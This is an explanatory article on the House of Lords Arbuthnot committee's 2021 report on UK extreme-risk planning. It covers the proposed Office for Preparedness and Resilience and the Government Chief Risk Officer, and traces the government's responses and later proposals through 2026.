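# The Arbuthnot committee's proposals for a UK Office for Preparedness and Resilience and a Government Chief Risk Officer

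## The committee and the faults it found in UK risk planning

The Arbuthnot committee, chaired by Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, was a temporary select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. From October 2020 to December 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it examined how the British government identifies and prepares for disasters that might strike the country. In its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee judged the existing system deficient and proposed a new public body, the Office for Preparedness and Resilience, to audit the country's readiness under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It also wanted Parliament to watch the subject more closely. Ministers reply to such reports but are not obliged to act on them. The committee ceased to exist when the report was published, according to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning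 Committee* web page.

The committee's terms of reference were to consider "risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards". Besides Arbuthnot, it had eleven members: Lords Browne of Ladyton, Clement-Jones, Mair, O'Shaughnessy, Rees of Ludlow, Robertson of Port Ellen, Triesman and Willetts, Baronesses McGregor-Smith and Symons of Vernham Dean, and Viscount Thurso. At the first hearing, several members declared a professional interest in the subject (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Arbuthnot owned a company called Electricity Resilience. Mair was an emeritus professor of civil engineering. Rees had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and Browne was a visiting researcher there. The committee therefore knew the field well, but was also unlikely to conclude that governments worry too much about rare disasters.

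The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, among them former chief scientific advisers, soldiers, insurers and mountain rescuers. It also read the "Official-Sensitive" version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious threats and hazards to the UK. This was the less secret of two versions, and the committee got permission to read it only in June 2021, the month the hearings ended. Members had therefore questioned most of their witnesses without having seen the document at the centre of the inquiry. They used it to check their conclusions but kept its contents out of the House of Lords report, so readers cannot verify that check.

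There was no accepted definition of an extreme risk, so the committee defined it as a high-impact event that would damage many parts of society at once and defeat the government's strategic objectives. The definition does not depend on likelihood. The committee meant to include slow-building dangers such as antimicrobial resistance and the collapse of ice sheets, though the word "event" fits them poorly. It borrowed its definition of resilience from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which is essentially a society's ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from a shock while keeping its basic functions going. The committee added psychological resilience to this definition. Its witnesses stressed that a society should have this ability whatever the shock. The British system of 2021 began with a list of specified dangers, and Tim Watson, who directed a cyber security centre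 at the University of Warwick, warned that optimising against such a list can weaken a country's general resilience.

### How the system worked in 2021

The NSRA covered about 130 risks, from terrorism and cyberattack to flooding, animal disease and war. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of some 150 people in the Cabinet Office, compiled it every two years from work that began in the departments. The environment department, for example, looked for environmental risks and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, a judgement between the most likely outcome and the worst conceivable one. Expert groups run by the Secretariat challenged the scenario and passed it back. The department then filled in a template that included scores for likelihood and impact, and its chief scientific adviser reviewed the result. Finally, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the Deputy National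 Security Advisers and committees of officials and ministers signed off the full assessment.

Both scores ran from one to five, and each extra point stood for a tenfold increase. A risk with a likelihood score of five was therefore ten thousand times as likely as one with a score of one. Both scales are multiplicative, so adding the two scores gives a rough ranking by expected harm, in which a scenario of likelihood two and impact five ranks level with one of likelihood five and impact two. This ranking depends on the likelihoods being about right, and the committee noted that for many risks they could be out by a factor of ten or more, which is at least a full point on the scale. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, also objected to the impact score because it averaged different kinds of harm. The House of Lords report lists seven, among them human welfare,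 economic damage and the environment. A scenario that scored five for human welfare and one for each of the other six would average less than two.

The likelihood was the chance of the event happening within the next two years. In the House of Lords transcript, Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director, said that a shorter period allows a more specific account of the risk, and that two years is long enough to improve the response to most emergencies. He thought climate change and other long-term trends were mainly matters for ordinary policymaking. Rees disagreed. Protective clothing keeps for ten years or more, he argued, so the sensible question is whether a pandemic will come while the stock is still usable. The arithmetic supports Rees's point, since at a steady 5 per cent a year, the chance of an event is about 10 per cent over two years and about 40 per cent over ten. Sir Patrick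 Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

Each risk then went to a Lead Government Department, which had to plan for it with help from others. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, led on pandemic influenza, and its secretary of state was accountable for the plans. The Secretariat settled disputes between departments. Local Resilience Forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, received printed copies of the Official-Sensitive text and wrote their own plans from it. The public got the National Risk Register, whose 2020 edition presented 38 risks in a 140-page PDF.

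### The figure of 100 deaths

Hargreaves told the committee that other governments regarded the British process as a "gold standard". The main evidence against it was Covid-19. Early in the report, the committee compared the British death toll with the "100 fatalities" that it said the government had previously projected. The UK had recorded 166,730 deaths caused by Covid-19 by 18 November 2021, so the projection looks far too low.

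It is also misleading. The figure comes from the 2017 National Risk Register, whose relevant entries the committee describes in a case study later in the same House of Lords report. The Register treated emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses, separately from pandemic influenza. For emerging diseases, it assumed several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. For influenza, it assumed that up to half the population might fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people might die. It rated both four out of five for likelihood over the following five years. The actual death toll was well within the influenza range. Neither number was "projected", because both were reasonable worst cases used for planning.

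Hargreaves, who had been in his post for about six weeks when he gave the committee its first evidence, said that Covid-19 fell between the two kinds of outbreak that planners had prepared for. They expected diseases such as Ebola and SARS to die out on their own. They expected a flu pandemic to spread through people with symptoms, and a vaccine to be available within four to six months. Covid-19 spread through people without symptoms, and the flu plans made no provision for lockdowns or closed borders. In the House of Lords transcript, Hargreaves defended the planning by saying that flu had been the consensus choice and that officials had not ignored any significant minority warning of coronaviruses.

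Yet the government had rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice in 2016, and had drawn lessons about quarantine, protective equipment and community sampling. The conclusion from Exercise Cygnus, another rehearsal that year, was that the country's plans could not cope with a severe flu pandemic. The committee found that central lessons of Cygnus had still not been acted on when Covid-19 arrived. The 100-death figure is therefore better evidence that dividing disease into separate entries left a gap than that the government had failed to imagine a deadly pandemic. The exercises suggest that even a well-understood weakness could go unfixed for years.

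### Secrecy and the lack of outside challenge

Hargreaves said that the overwhelming majority of the 130 risks also appeared in the public Register. Outsiders could not properly see how departments had arrived at their scenarios and scores. Ian Lisk chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of public bodies that scrutinises parts of the NSRA. He told the committee that even some of the partnership's agencies lacked the clearance to review the whole process. Another witness accepted secrecy for malicious risks but argued that for other risks it mainly kept out people who might correct the assumptions. (The House of Lords report attributes this remark to David Blagden, a security lecturer at Exeter, but its footnote cites Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform.) After reading the Official-Sensitive version, the committee called the secrecy around it unwarranted and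 wanted much of the text published.

In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of 27 January, Blagden described drawbacks of publishing a list of dangers. Politicians do not want events to prove them wrong, so they add entries or broaden existing ones. The 2015 list included "instability overseas", which could mean almost anything. Politicians are also reluctant to name hostile states. Blagden still opposed returning to a private list, and preferred a frank public document with classified analysis beneath it. The committee asked the government to publish the Official-Sensitive text except where doing so would directly endanger national security. This proposal would leave politicians with the same incentive to add or broaden entries, and extend it to a longer document.

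Hargreaves conceded the committee's point that risk planning needed more independent challenge. Departments did consult outsiders, and nine expert groups scrutinised some of the cross-cutting risks, but details of the groups' membership were not readily available. Hargreaves acknowledged that officials who convene experts tend to choose people they know or agree with, and he called finding independent challenge "probably our highest priority for the next round". But he worried that, with 130 risks, an open invitation could overwhelm the process. The government also hardly involved businesses. Adam Marshall, a former head of the British Chambers of Commerce, could not recall one invitation from central government to discuss risk and its wider effects on society or the economy.

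Several witnesses wanted a standing arrangement instead of occasional consultation. Watson suggested permanent teams drawn from government, universities and companies. Suzanne Raine, a lecturer at Cambridge, went further and doubted that Britain had a national security risk assessment system at all, since for most risks no one was formally responsible for raising an alarm when the danger changed. She made an exception for terrorism, where dedicated analysts receive all the government's information and somebody has to act when they issue a warning. Ed Butler of Pool Re, the terrorism reinsurer, proposed extending that model, and Arbuthnot replied, according to the House of Lords transcript, that the committee might well recommend it. The committee eventually backed an independent auditor of preparedness, a different role from issuing warnings.

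### Separate departments and no audit

Witnesses thought the Lead Government Department principle was sound in theory, as the simplest way to make somebody responsible, but almost every serious risk crosses departmental lines. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, described tests in which 40 per cent of simulated failures in the electricity system caused other infrastructure to fail too. He also reported that 15 per cent of British homes are at risk of flooding, while 60 per cent depend on infrastructure that is at risk. Hargreaves maintained that departments generally consulted each other well, though he said the plans that followed the assessment could be improved. Evidence from the pandemic contradicts his view of consultation. Pickles said the Department for Education had no specific policy for responding to a pandemic, and Ministry of Defence representatives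 reported from an exercise on Covid-19 and Brexit that departments were potentially planning in isolation. The Secretariat could encourage departments to work together and settle their disagreements, but it had no power to compel them.

The committee also heard this complaint in its session on technology, one of several on particular risks. The House of Lords' notice *13 January 2021* (2021) announced questions on whether the UK was managing technological advances effectively. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of that day, Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, argued that artificial intelligence is a general technology like steam, and that listing it as a risk alongside flooding would miss most of its effects. He preferred to start from bad outcomes, such as the collapse of infrastructure, and ask every department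 what might contribute to them. Simon Beard of CSER criticised the short horizon and the classified process, and CSER repeated both points in *S.J. Beard presented Evidence to the House of Lords Inquiry* (2021). Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce asked for international co-operation and a stronger voice for safety-critical industry, and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* praised Swedish exercises in which top leaders take part. This evidence supported the committee's criticisms of risk planning more than its proposed remedies. Cave doubted that the Cabinet Office's oversight needed strengthening, and the committee cited none of the four witnesses in its arguments on secrecy, silos and audit or in its case for the new Office.

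Planning in separate departments was a bigger problem because nobody formally checked the results. Hargreaves told the committee that the Secretariat did not review every department's plans each year for completeness. It watched the gravest risks most closely and, where it saw a weakness, used the Cabinet Office's convening power and the Prime Minister's authority to apply pressure. "It is carrot rather than stick," he said of its work with departments and local forums. He added that departments took their duties seriously and very seldom needed cajoling, but without an audit he had little means of showing that their plans were good.

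Pickles described a "woeful lack of scrutiny and accountability", and the committee admitted that Parliament had been too passive to make up for it. Of the faults the committee identified, this one has the firmest support from outside the inquiry. In November 2021 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, examined the government's preparedness for Covid-19 and found limited oversight of plans and a failure to learn from exercises. The committee supported a Commons pandemic inquiry's recommendation to strengthen the Secretariat so that departments' plans would face proper stress tests. But Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, doubted that the Secretariat had "the levers or the authority" to make departments build risk into their decisions, and more staff alone would not provide either.

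## The Office for Preparedness and Resilience

To remedy the lack of outside scrutiny, the committee recommended a permanent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer, in paragraph 79 of the House of Lords report. The office would be a non-departmental body, a public body that does government work but sits outside any ministry. Several witnesses had asked for something similar. Tim Stone, chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, wanted a properly accountable group independent of electoral cycles. Brian Collins, vice-chair of the National Preparedness Commission, wanted a body at arm's length from government, but warned that "the length of the arm is critical". The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter wanted a person or body with a high public profile.

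### Powers and duties

The Office's main job would be to judge how ready the country was, independently of the departments that wrote the plans. It would set standards of preparation, specify the capabilities the country needed, audit departments against both and publish its own analysis of British resilience. In its audits, the Office would conduct "deep dives" into how departments managed risk, look for where they had failed to invest, and estimate what that failure might cost.

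The Office could commission research and set up temporary expert groups on particular subjects. A standing council of experts would challenge its work and guide its strategy. The committee also wanted a forum for businesses because it considered their existing conversations with government ad hoc and insufficient. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat would remain in the Cabinet Office under a new name and convene working groups on risks that crossed departmental boundaries.

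The Office would also keep a digital library of lessons from all major exercises and emergencies, open to officials, local responders, the devolved administrations and parliamentarians. This is the least convincing of its duties. Karen Reddin, who gave evidence on exercises, said that organisations often identify lessons and write them up, then turn to competing priorities. A library would help new staff find past lessons, but Whitehall already had the findings of Exercise Cygnus and failed to act on them. The committee's separate proposal to check on lessons after one, two and five years comes closer to addressing that failure.

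### A pandemic under the old system and the new

Charlotte Pickles gave evidence that the Department for Education had no specific pandemic policy. Under the old system, the health department took the lead and nobody regularly audited the other departments, so the education department could go without a policy until an outbreak forced it to improvise one.

The Office would use the pandemic entries in the NSRA to set standards for what the country should be able to do. The committee gave no examples, but one might be the ability to teach children through a long school closure. The committee wanted departments to plan for every risk that could affect them, so the education department would need its own pandemic plan. The Secretariat would bring education and health officials together, and a subcommittee of the National Security Council would discuss the risk. The Office would then audit the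 education department and, if it had no plan, estimate the cost of not having one. Parliament would receive the audit report.

The Office would improve matters by finding the gap before the outbreak. What happens after that is much less certain, because the Office could not order the department to write a plan or give it money to carry one out. The department might accept the criticism and still delay the work, as the government did after Cygnus.

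### Why governments put off preparing

The committee's deeper argument for an independent body was that ministers have little to gain from preparing for rare disasters. Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, his colleague at Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, argued that any one major risk is unlikely to materialise during a government's term, so a government that prepares will probably see no return and the public may think it has wasted money. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, said that as a result departments, prompted by the Treasury, invest in what is happening now and find it hard to pay for capacity they might never use.

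Yet the committee cited research estimating that the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the costs, and are ten times the costs or more for some adaptations to climate change. If these estimates and the description of the incentives are right, governments of every party will neglect work that would save the country money.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost £10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so its average cost is £100 million a year. A programme that halved the damage would save an average of £50 million a year and cost £20 million a year. But the disaster has only about a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of happening within a five-year Parliament. Otherwise, ministers would have spent £100 million with no visible benefit.

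This reasoning applies to each risk separately. If the country faced twenty unrelated dangers of this kind, the chance that at least one would strike within five years would be about 63 per cent. Even a purely self-interested prime minister would then want the country to be generally ready, though the department responsible for any one danger would still have little reason to spend. This supports the committee's preference for general resilience and for a body that looks across departments. It also means short parliamentary terms cannot fully explain neglect.

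The committee also blamed the Treasury's Green Book, the official guidance on appraising public spending. The Green Book discounts future costs and benefits, so they count for less the later they arrive. The committee said this favours short-term gains and discourages spending on risk. This criticism is weaker than Ricketts's. In the example above, costs and benefits both recur every year, so discounting reduces them equally and the programme is still worth two and a half times what it costs.

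Discounting matters more when most of the cost comes at the start. Suppose a £500 million flood barrier would save an average of £50 million a year for thirty years. The savings add up to £1.5 billion, but discounting them at 3.5 per cent, the Green Book's standard rate in 2021, reduces their value to about £920 million, which is still more than the barrier costs. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, made the better objection that the method does not suit insurance against rare and extreme events. If the estimated likelihood of flooding could be wrong by a factor of ten, the barrier might save £5 million a year or £500 million, and that uncertainty matters far more than the discount rate.

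An auditor without a budget would not alter these odds. It could, however, make neglect embarrassing at once. A minister might reasonably bet on leaving office before the disaster, but an audit would come round every year. One witness wanted the new body to publicise its findings aggressively, "stir it up politically" and report annually on whether the government had done as recommended. (The House of Lords report attributes these words to Spiegelhalter, but its footnote cites Letwin. The speaker refers to "all three of us", which fits Letwin's session with Dame Margaret Beckett and Lord O'Donnell.)

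Embarrassment would probably work best where the remedy is cheap. Writing the missing education policy would have taken mainly officials' time, and a minister would find it easier to produce one than to defend not having it. Spare hospital capacity or a large stockpile costs money every year, and a minister might well prefer a critical report to that expense. The incentive to neglect preparation is also strongest in these expensive cases.

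### The spending target

The committee addressed funding separately by proposing a "flexible and evidence-based" target for spending on resilience. The government would base the target on the capabilities and preventive measures that the Office identified as necessary. A register of ageing infrastructure would help. Stone had asked where he could find a two-page annual summary of the remaining useful life of nationally significant assets. The committee cited the 2018 collapse of the Morandi bridge in Genoa, which killed 43 people, as an example of what poor maintenance can do.

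Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, noted that the National Risk Register mentioned £5 billion or £6 billion of spending on flood relief without showing whether this was the right amount. Sir John Beddington suggested allocating funds according to each risk's position on the likelihood and impact matrix. The committee's approach, a list of capabilities, is better because money can do much more about some grave risks than about others, and the list at least shows what the money would buy.

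But the committee proposed no sum, share of public spending or date, and the Treasury could easily weaken such a flexible target. The Office would also have a reason to ask for generous capabilities, since it would not have to cut anything else to pay for them. In practice, the Treasury would still have to weigh the Office's list against schools and hospitals. The target would usefully have made this choice easier for outsiders to see, but it would not have committed anyone to spend more.

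### Doubts about the design

Letwin wanted a body with statutory powers, but the committee specified only a "non-departmental" one. Ministers can set up such a body without legislation and can usually abolish it just as easily. An Act of Parliament could give the Office a right to see departments' plans, protect its freedom to publish and oblige the government to reply. Paragraph 79 contains none of these safeguards and does not specify who would appoint the Office's head or set its budget. The committee's own wait to read the NSRA had shown that access to documents was an obvious difficulty.

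The committee also wanted ministers to sign off the annual reports that accompanied the audits. It may have meant that ministers should take responsibility for the state of their departments. But if it meant that they should approve the auditor's findings, the Office would not have the independence the witnesses had wanted.

Another weakness is that the Office would audit departments against standards it had written itself. It would understand the purpose of those standards, but it would be badly placed to discover that they were wrong. If the Office had existed in 2018, it would have benchmarked plans against an assessment that treated influenza as the main pandemic danger, and it might have passed a department that was ready for influenza but not for Covid-19. The expert council would be the main safeguard, if its members did not share the Office's assumptions.

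A witness to a later parliamentary inquiry described an arrangement that separates oversight from scrutiny. Someone with real power, from outside the department responsible for a risk, would oversee that department's work. Independent experts answerable to Parliament would scrutinise both the department and its overseer. The Arbuthnot committee proposed giving both jobs to one organisation, with little of the power that an overseer needs.

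### The government's reply

Ministers deferred a decision on the Office. In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), published on 17 March, they agreed in principle that accountability and cross-government checks on risk planning should be stronger. They promised "further consideration" of the Office after the public inquiry into Covid-19 and a review of crisis capabilities under the Home Office's permanent secretary. They also warned against weakening the accountability of the people who already managed risks.

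In the meantime, the government said it was tackling the underlying problems "within existing structures". It would pilot stronger standards for emergency preparedness that year. The Emergency Planning College would compile lessons from major exercises and emergencies, and officials would test a repository of good practice by the end of 2022. The government cited two sources of outside expertise: the UK Resilience Forum, set up in 2021, and a "semi-independent" review of the NSRA's methods by the Royal Academy of Engineering.

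These measures covered much of the Office's work, but none was a permanent outside audit. The government's claim that it already monitored preparedness through horizon scanning was particularly weak. Horizon scanning is a search for new dangers, so it would not reveal that the education department lacked a plan for a known one. Ministers agreed with the principle of investing in resilience but set no spending target, and left the question of money to the forthcoming resilience strategy.

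The House of Lords did not debate the report until 12 January 2023, more than a year after its publication. Arbuthnot opened by contrasting the earlier confidence in British planning with a Covid-19 death toll that had reached 211,000, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023). The government had said it would wait for the findings of the Covid-19 inquiry, which would not publish its first report for another eighteen months.

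### The Covid-19 Inquiry's version

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, published on 18 July 2024, gave the idea much stronger backing. Its last recommendation was an independent statutory body for preparedness and response, which Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, introduced with the words "Lastly and most importantly" in her statement on the report. Although the inquiry was about the Covid-19 pandemic, the body was to deal with every "whole-system civil emergency".

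The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* give the body four duties:

1. advise the UK government and the devolved administrations independently on planning and preparedness;
2. consult voluntary groups and directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people;
3. assess the state of preparedness across the UK;
4. recommend the capacity and capabilities that the country will need.

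The inquiry wanted ministers to set up the body within twelve months without legislation, and to establish it in law afterwards. This was a sensible way to get it working quickly without leaving it permanently dependent on ministers' goodwill.

The inquiry also divided the work more clearly than the Arbuthnot committee had. The inquiry wanted to abolish the Lead Government Department model for whole-system emergencies and make the Cabinet Office responsible for monitoring other departments, helping them correct problems and escalating any that remained. The independent body would assess and advise from outside. In the education example, the Cabinet Office would have to chase the missing plan, and the independent body could report publicly if the Cabinet Office failed to. The body would still recommend capabilities and then assess the country's readiness, so some of the difficulty with assessing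 against its own standards would remain.

The government replied on 16 January 2025. Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers had "swerved" the new body. A week later, a minister told the Lords that the government agreed with the need for independent strategic advice and challenge, including "red teams", groups that attack a plan's assumptions. The minister added that the Cabinet Office would do more about catastrophic risks, but lead departments would keep their role in smaller emergencies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

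Advice and red teams help officials who want to find mistakes, but they are a poor substitute for a body that can assess a department whether or not the department welcomes it, and whose existence does not depend on the minister it criticises. The government went further on recording lessons. In its response to the inquiry, it pointed to a public digest of lessons from major exercises and emergencies, and agreed to publish findings from its largest national exercises unless there was a good reason, such as national security, to withhold them. The government has therefore come closer to building the library than any other part of the Arbuthnot committee's design, though the library was also the part least likely to change a department's behaviour.

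### The position in 2026

The inquiry's twelve-month deadline passed in July 2025. On 9 July 2026, a peer from the minister's own party was still calling for an independent body, in a Lords speech republished by Westminster Brief. The peer wanted a bill on defence readiness to create an arm's-length body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee", which would assess the government's work and support annual reports to Parliament.

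The Climate Change Committee, a statutory adviser, recommends limits on British emissions and reports on progress towards them. It too helps to set the standard against which it judges the government, but Parliament approves the limits and gives them legal force. Ministers or Parliament could likewise adopt standards proposed by a preparedness body. Progress would be harder to measure, however, because a country's readiness for a pandemic, a cyberattack and a failed dam cannot be added up into a single total as emissions can.

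The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, a new committee chaired by Baroness Coussins, chose a different remedy in 2026. Its report, *Are we ready?*, calls for a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer at permanent secretary level and an annual statement by the Prime Minister. Williams (2026), a consultancy's summary of the report with the same title, also lists a subcommittee of the National Security Council and a Head of Preparedness in each department. All of these posts would be inside government, and neither the committee's summary of its recommendations nor Williams's account of the governance chapter includes an independent body.

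A powerful minister could make departments co-operate, which the Office could not. But the government would then judge its own preparations, and the Arbuthnot committee had doubted that a minister could overcome the incentive to spend elsewhere. The 2026 committee asked for regular publication of British performance against seven NATO commitments on civil preparedness. Those commitments would provide an outside standard, but someone outside government would still need to check the results.

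On 26 November 2026 the government published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), a 79-page document intended as a common baseline for national resilience. It gives an auditor a standard to measure departments against, which the 2021 system lacked. Because the Cabinet Office wrote it, an independent body could now audit departments against standards it did not set itself. There may also soon be a suitable opportunity to legislate, since the UK Government (2026) reported in July that it had invited views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning.

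## The Government Chief Risk Officer

The committee's House of Lords report proposes a new Government Chief Risk Officer to head the Office for Preparedness and Resilience. It does not specify the officer's rank, term of office or any powers separate from those of the Office. In the 2023 Lords debate, Arbuthnot said the committee had proposed the Office and its head because governments need independent challenge to avoid complacency and groupthink (transcript on Parallel Parliament).

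The title "Chief Risk Officer" comes from business, where it usually means someone who manages risk. The committee wanted someone who would mainly audit how others manage it. Much of the dispute over the post arose because officials objected to a risk manager, while supporters often had an auditor or adviser in mind.

### What a chief risk officer does in a company

In a bank, the lenders and traders who take risks are responsible for them. A chief risk officer who does not work for them sets limits, adds up exposures across divisions and warns the board when the total is too large. Internal auditors check that everyone is doing this properly. Risk managers call this arrangement the "three lines of defence". If one division lends to housebuilders and another holds mortgage-backed bonds, each might stay within its own limit, yet a fall in house prices would hurt both at once. Someone has to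 look at both divisions' books to notice this.

The British government also needs someone to take this wider view. Dame Meg Hillier, who chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, said she had sat on Cabinet committees for pandemic planning and still not seen the full range of a pandemic's effects on business, schools and the economy.

The comparison with banks works less well once the officer has found a problem. A bank can measure most of its exposures in pounds and sell a business that has become too dangerous, but the government has no common unit for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, and it cannot stop running hospitals. A bank that manages risk badly may also lose its licence, but Hillier accepted that no regulator could realistically shut down a department.

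Companies also agree a "risk appetite", the amount of risk they will accept to meet their objectives. Adam Marshall, the former head of the British Chambers of Commerce, told the Arbuthnot committee that government generally tries to eliminate risk instead. For government, setting a risk appetite would mean deciding how many flooded homes or overcrowded hospitals to tolerate, and how much to tax people to prevent more. An official could show ministers that they were making this choice, but should not make it for them.

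The Future of Humanity Institute (2021), then a research centre at Oxford, proposed a post closer to the banking model. Its Chief Risk Officer would be the "single point of accountability" for ensuring that the government managed extreme risks effectively, while eight units inside departments did the daily work. The title would have suited this officer better than the Arbuthnot committee's auditor, but the objections that senior officials soon raised would also have applied much more strongly to this officer.

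### The permanent secretaries' objections

On 12 January 2022, five weeks after the Arbuthnot committee reported, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned two permanent secretaries about the proposed post. Alex Chisholm of the Cabinet Office said that the government had not settled its view but that he was "a little bit sceptical" (Public Accounts Committee transcript, *Government preparedness for COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2022). He feared that people in departments would come to see risk as somebody else's problem.

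Chisholm was defending the system of accounting officers. Each department has one, usually its permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department is run and how it spends money. Sir Chris Wormald, then the accounting officer for health, said the Treasury advised him on the rules for public money but the decision remained his. If he got it wrong, he could not defend himself by saying "The Treasury told me so". He said it would be "tremendously convenient" for someone else to be accountable for all his risks, but he did not think it would be right.

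Wormald also thought the job was too big. He said government makes up about 40 per cent of the economy and guessed that the biggest bank makes up 0.1 per cent. Chisholm added that a bank's risks are financial, whereas no single person could be an authority on all of the government's 130 risks.

These are good reasons not to put one person in charge of managing every risk, but one person could still check that somebody is managing each of them. Hillier pointed out that the government's chief scientist also has to cover many subjects. The head of the National Audit Office certifies every department's accounts without being an expert on tanks, benefits or hospitals.

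Wormald replied that regulators already did similar work in particular sectors. The Care Quality Commission, for example, asks hospitals and care homes how they manage risk. Hillier answered that the Commission would not have tested plans for a pandemic in which every care home had to shut out visitors. A sector regulator is likely to miss this kind of danger, because the cause lies outside the sector and the effects reach well beyond it.

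### Whether an auditor would blur accountability

The two sides misunderstood each other for part of the hearing. Hillier said that Roger Hargreaves, as a director in the Cabinet Office, would find it hard to tell an accounting officer what to do. Wormald took this to mean that a risk officer might give the Chief Medical Officer orders about epidemiology, which Hillier denied. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, another member, said with "increasing frustration" that the officer would advise across government and take no responsibility away from accounting officers. When Hillier compared the role to an audit, both permanent secretaries agreed that this was "congruent" with their position.

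Hargreaves had already told the MPs that his unit was preparing something similar. It hoped to pilot an audit of departments' emergency planning that year, like the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's reviews of major projects. The audit would not make any one individual responsible, but he thought it would achieve much of what the MPs wanted. It would still have left the Cabinet Office checking on other departments.

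The accountability objection therefore applies more strongly to a risk officer who acts as a manager than to one who acts as an auditor. A manager who approves a department's plan shares the blame if it fails, which gives the permanent secretary an excuse. The National Audit Office audits departments' accounts, but nobody holds it responsible for their waste.

Chisholm's fear of buck-passing also assumes that the existing system prevents it. But Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the Deputy Prime Minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that when one department leads on a risk, others sometimes conclude that they need not worry about how it would affect them. The Department for Education's lack of a pandemic policy fits his description.

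The Arbuthnot committee's auditor could still blur responsibility, because a department whose plan failed could reply that it had passed the Office's audit. Parliament could deal with this by treating a clean audit the way Wormald treats the Treasury's advice, which informs the accounting officer's decision but does not excuse it.

### The MPs' version of the post

The Public Accounts Committee was not persuaded by the officials. Its report of 23 March 2022 found that nobody in government was responsible for looking at cross-departmental risks as a whole, or for ensuring that all departments were ready for them and prompting those that were not (Markson, 2022, *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*). The MPs wanted an independent officer senior enough to challenge the heads of departments, and compared the role to those of the chief medical and scientific officers.

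They also wanted the officer to have authority to set strategic direction and co-ordinate resources. This made their proposal more open to objection than the Arbuthnot committee's, because an officer who decides where resources go is partly a manager, and the permanent secretaries could fairly ask who would be accountable for the results.

Four weeks later, the Government Actuary's Department published a blog post, *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022). It concluded that under both committees' proposals the officer would manage no risks, and accounting officers would remain responsible. This is right about the Arbuthnot committee's officer, who would be an auditor, but it understates the role the MPs proposed. The post itself quotes them as wanting someone to "proactively manage" the resolution of system-wide concerns.

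The actuaries also distinguished risks to the government's own operations and policies from risks to the country. Finance staff generally deal with a failing government project, for example, while policy officials deal with flooding. A Chief Risk Officer would focus mainly on risks to the country. The officer might also work with insurers on dangers too large for private companies to cover alone. The blog post left open the political questions of which risks to prepare for, how much resilience to buy and who should pay.

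The government had meanwhile decided to appoint a Head of the Risk Profession, as Nigel Boardman had recommended in his review of pandemic procurement. Cat Little, who led the government's finance function, hoped to have someone in post by 1 April 2022, according to Markson, but the appointment was still under way when the actuaries wrote on 20 April. The new head would lead a Treasury centre that improves risk management skills and encourages departments to work together. Better-trained staff would be useful, but the post carried no duty to check whether each department was ready for a pandemic. A witness later told a parliamentary inquiry that the creation of a chief risk officer "has not happened" (UK Parliament).

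### A minister for resilience

Several witnesses had suggested giving the job to a minister instead. The Arbuthnot committee (House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, 2021) rejected this, largely on the evidence of Sir Oliver Letwin, who had held the resilience brief. He told the committee that he had struggled for years to interest his colleagues in resilience, particularly those in the Treasury. He said that a resilience minister would be "starved of funds" for the same reasons as everyone else, and would never have the rank to make the Prime Minister and the Chancellor spend money on something that was not happening.

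Letwin gave the example of the timing and navigation systems that deliveries, transport and finance depend on. Officials had written a strategy for protecting them, and as he understood it, departments were having an "almighty row" because none wanted to be responsible. Whichever department took responsibility would have to find the money.

His evidence also contains a counterexample, the Ministry of Defence, which he said plans seriously for things that have not happened and spends a lot of public money doing so. A ministry can evidently obtain funds to prepare for events that may never happen. But the Ministry of Defence seeks money for armed forces that it runs, whereas a resilience minister in the Cabinet Office would be seeking money for hospital beds and flood barriers that belong to other departments.

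Two witnesses in 2026 described the same constraint. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that under the British constitution the accountable secretary of state controls the money. Paddy McGuinness, Deputy National Security Adviser from 2014 to 2018, said he had three powers: he could call a meeting that people had to attend, interfere with their money through the Treasury, and get the Prime Minister to reprimand a secretary of state. The last two depended on people more powerful than he was.

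Neville-Jones nevertheless praised Letwin as one of the best senior ministers she had come across, who "really made things function". Letwin's own account of the job was much gloomier. Both accounts may be right, since a forceful minister can make departments work together without persuading the Treasury to fund preparations for rare disasters.

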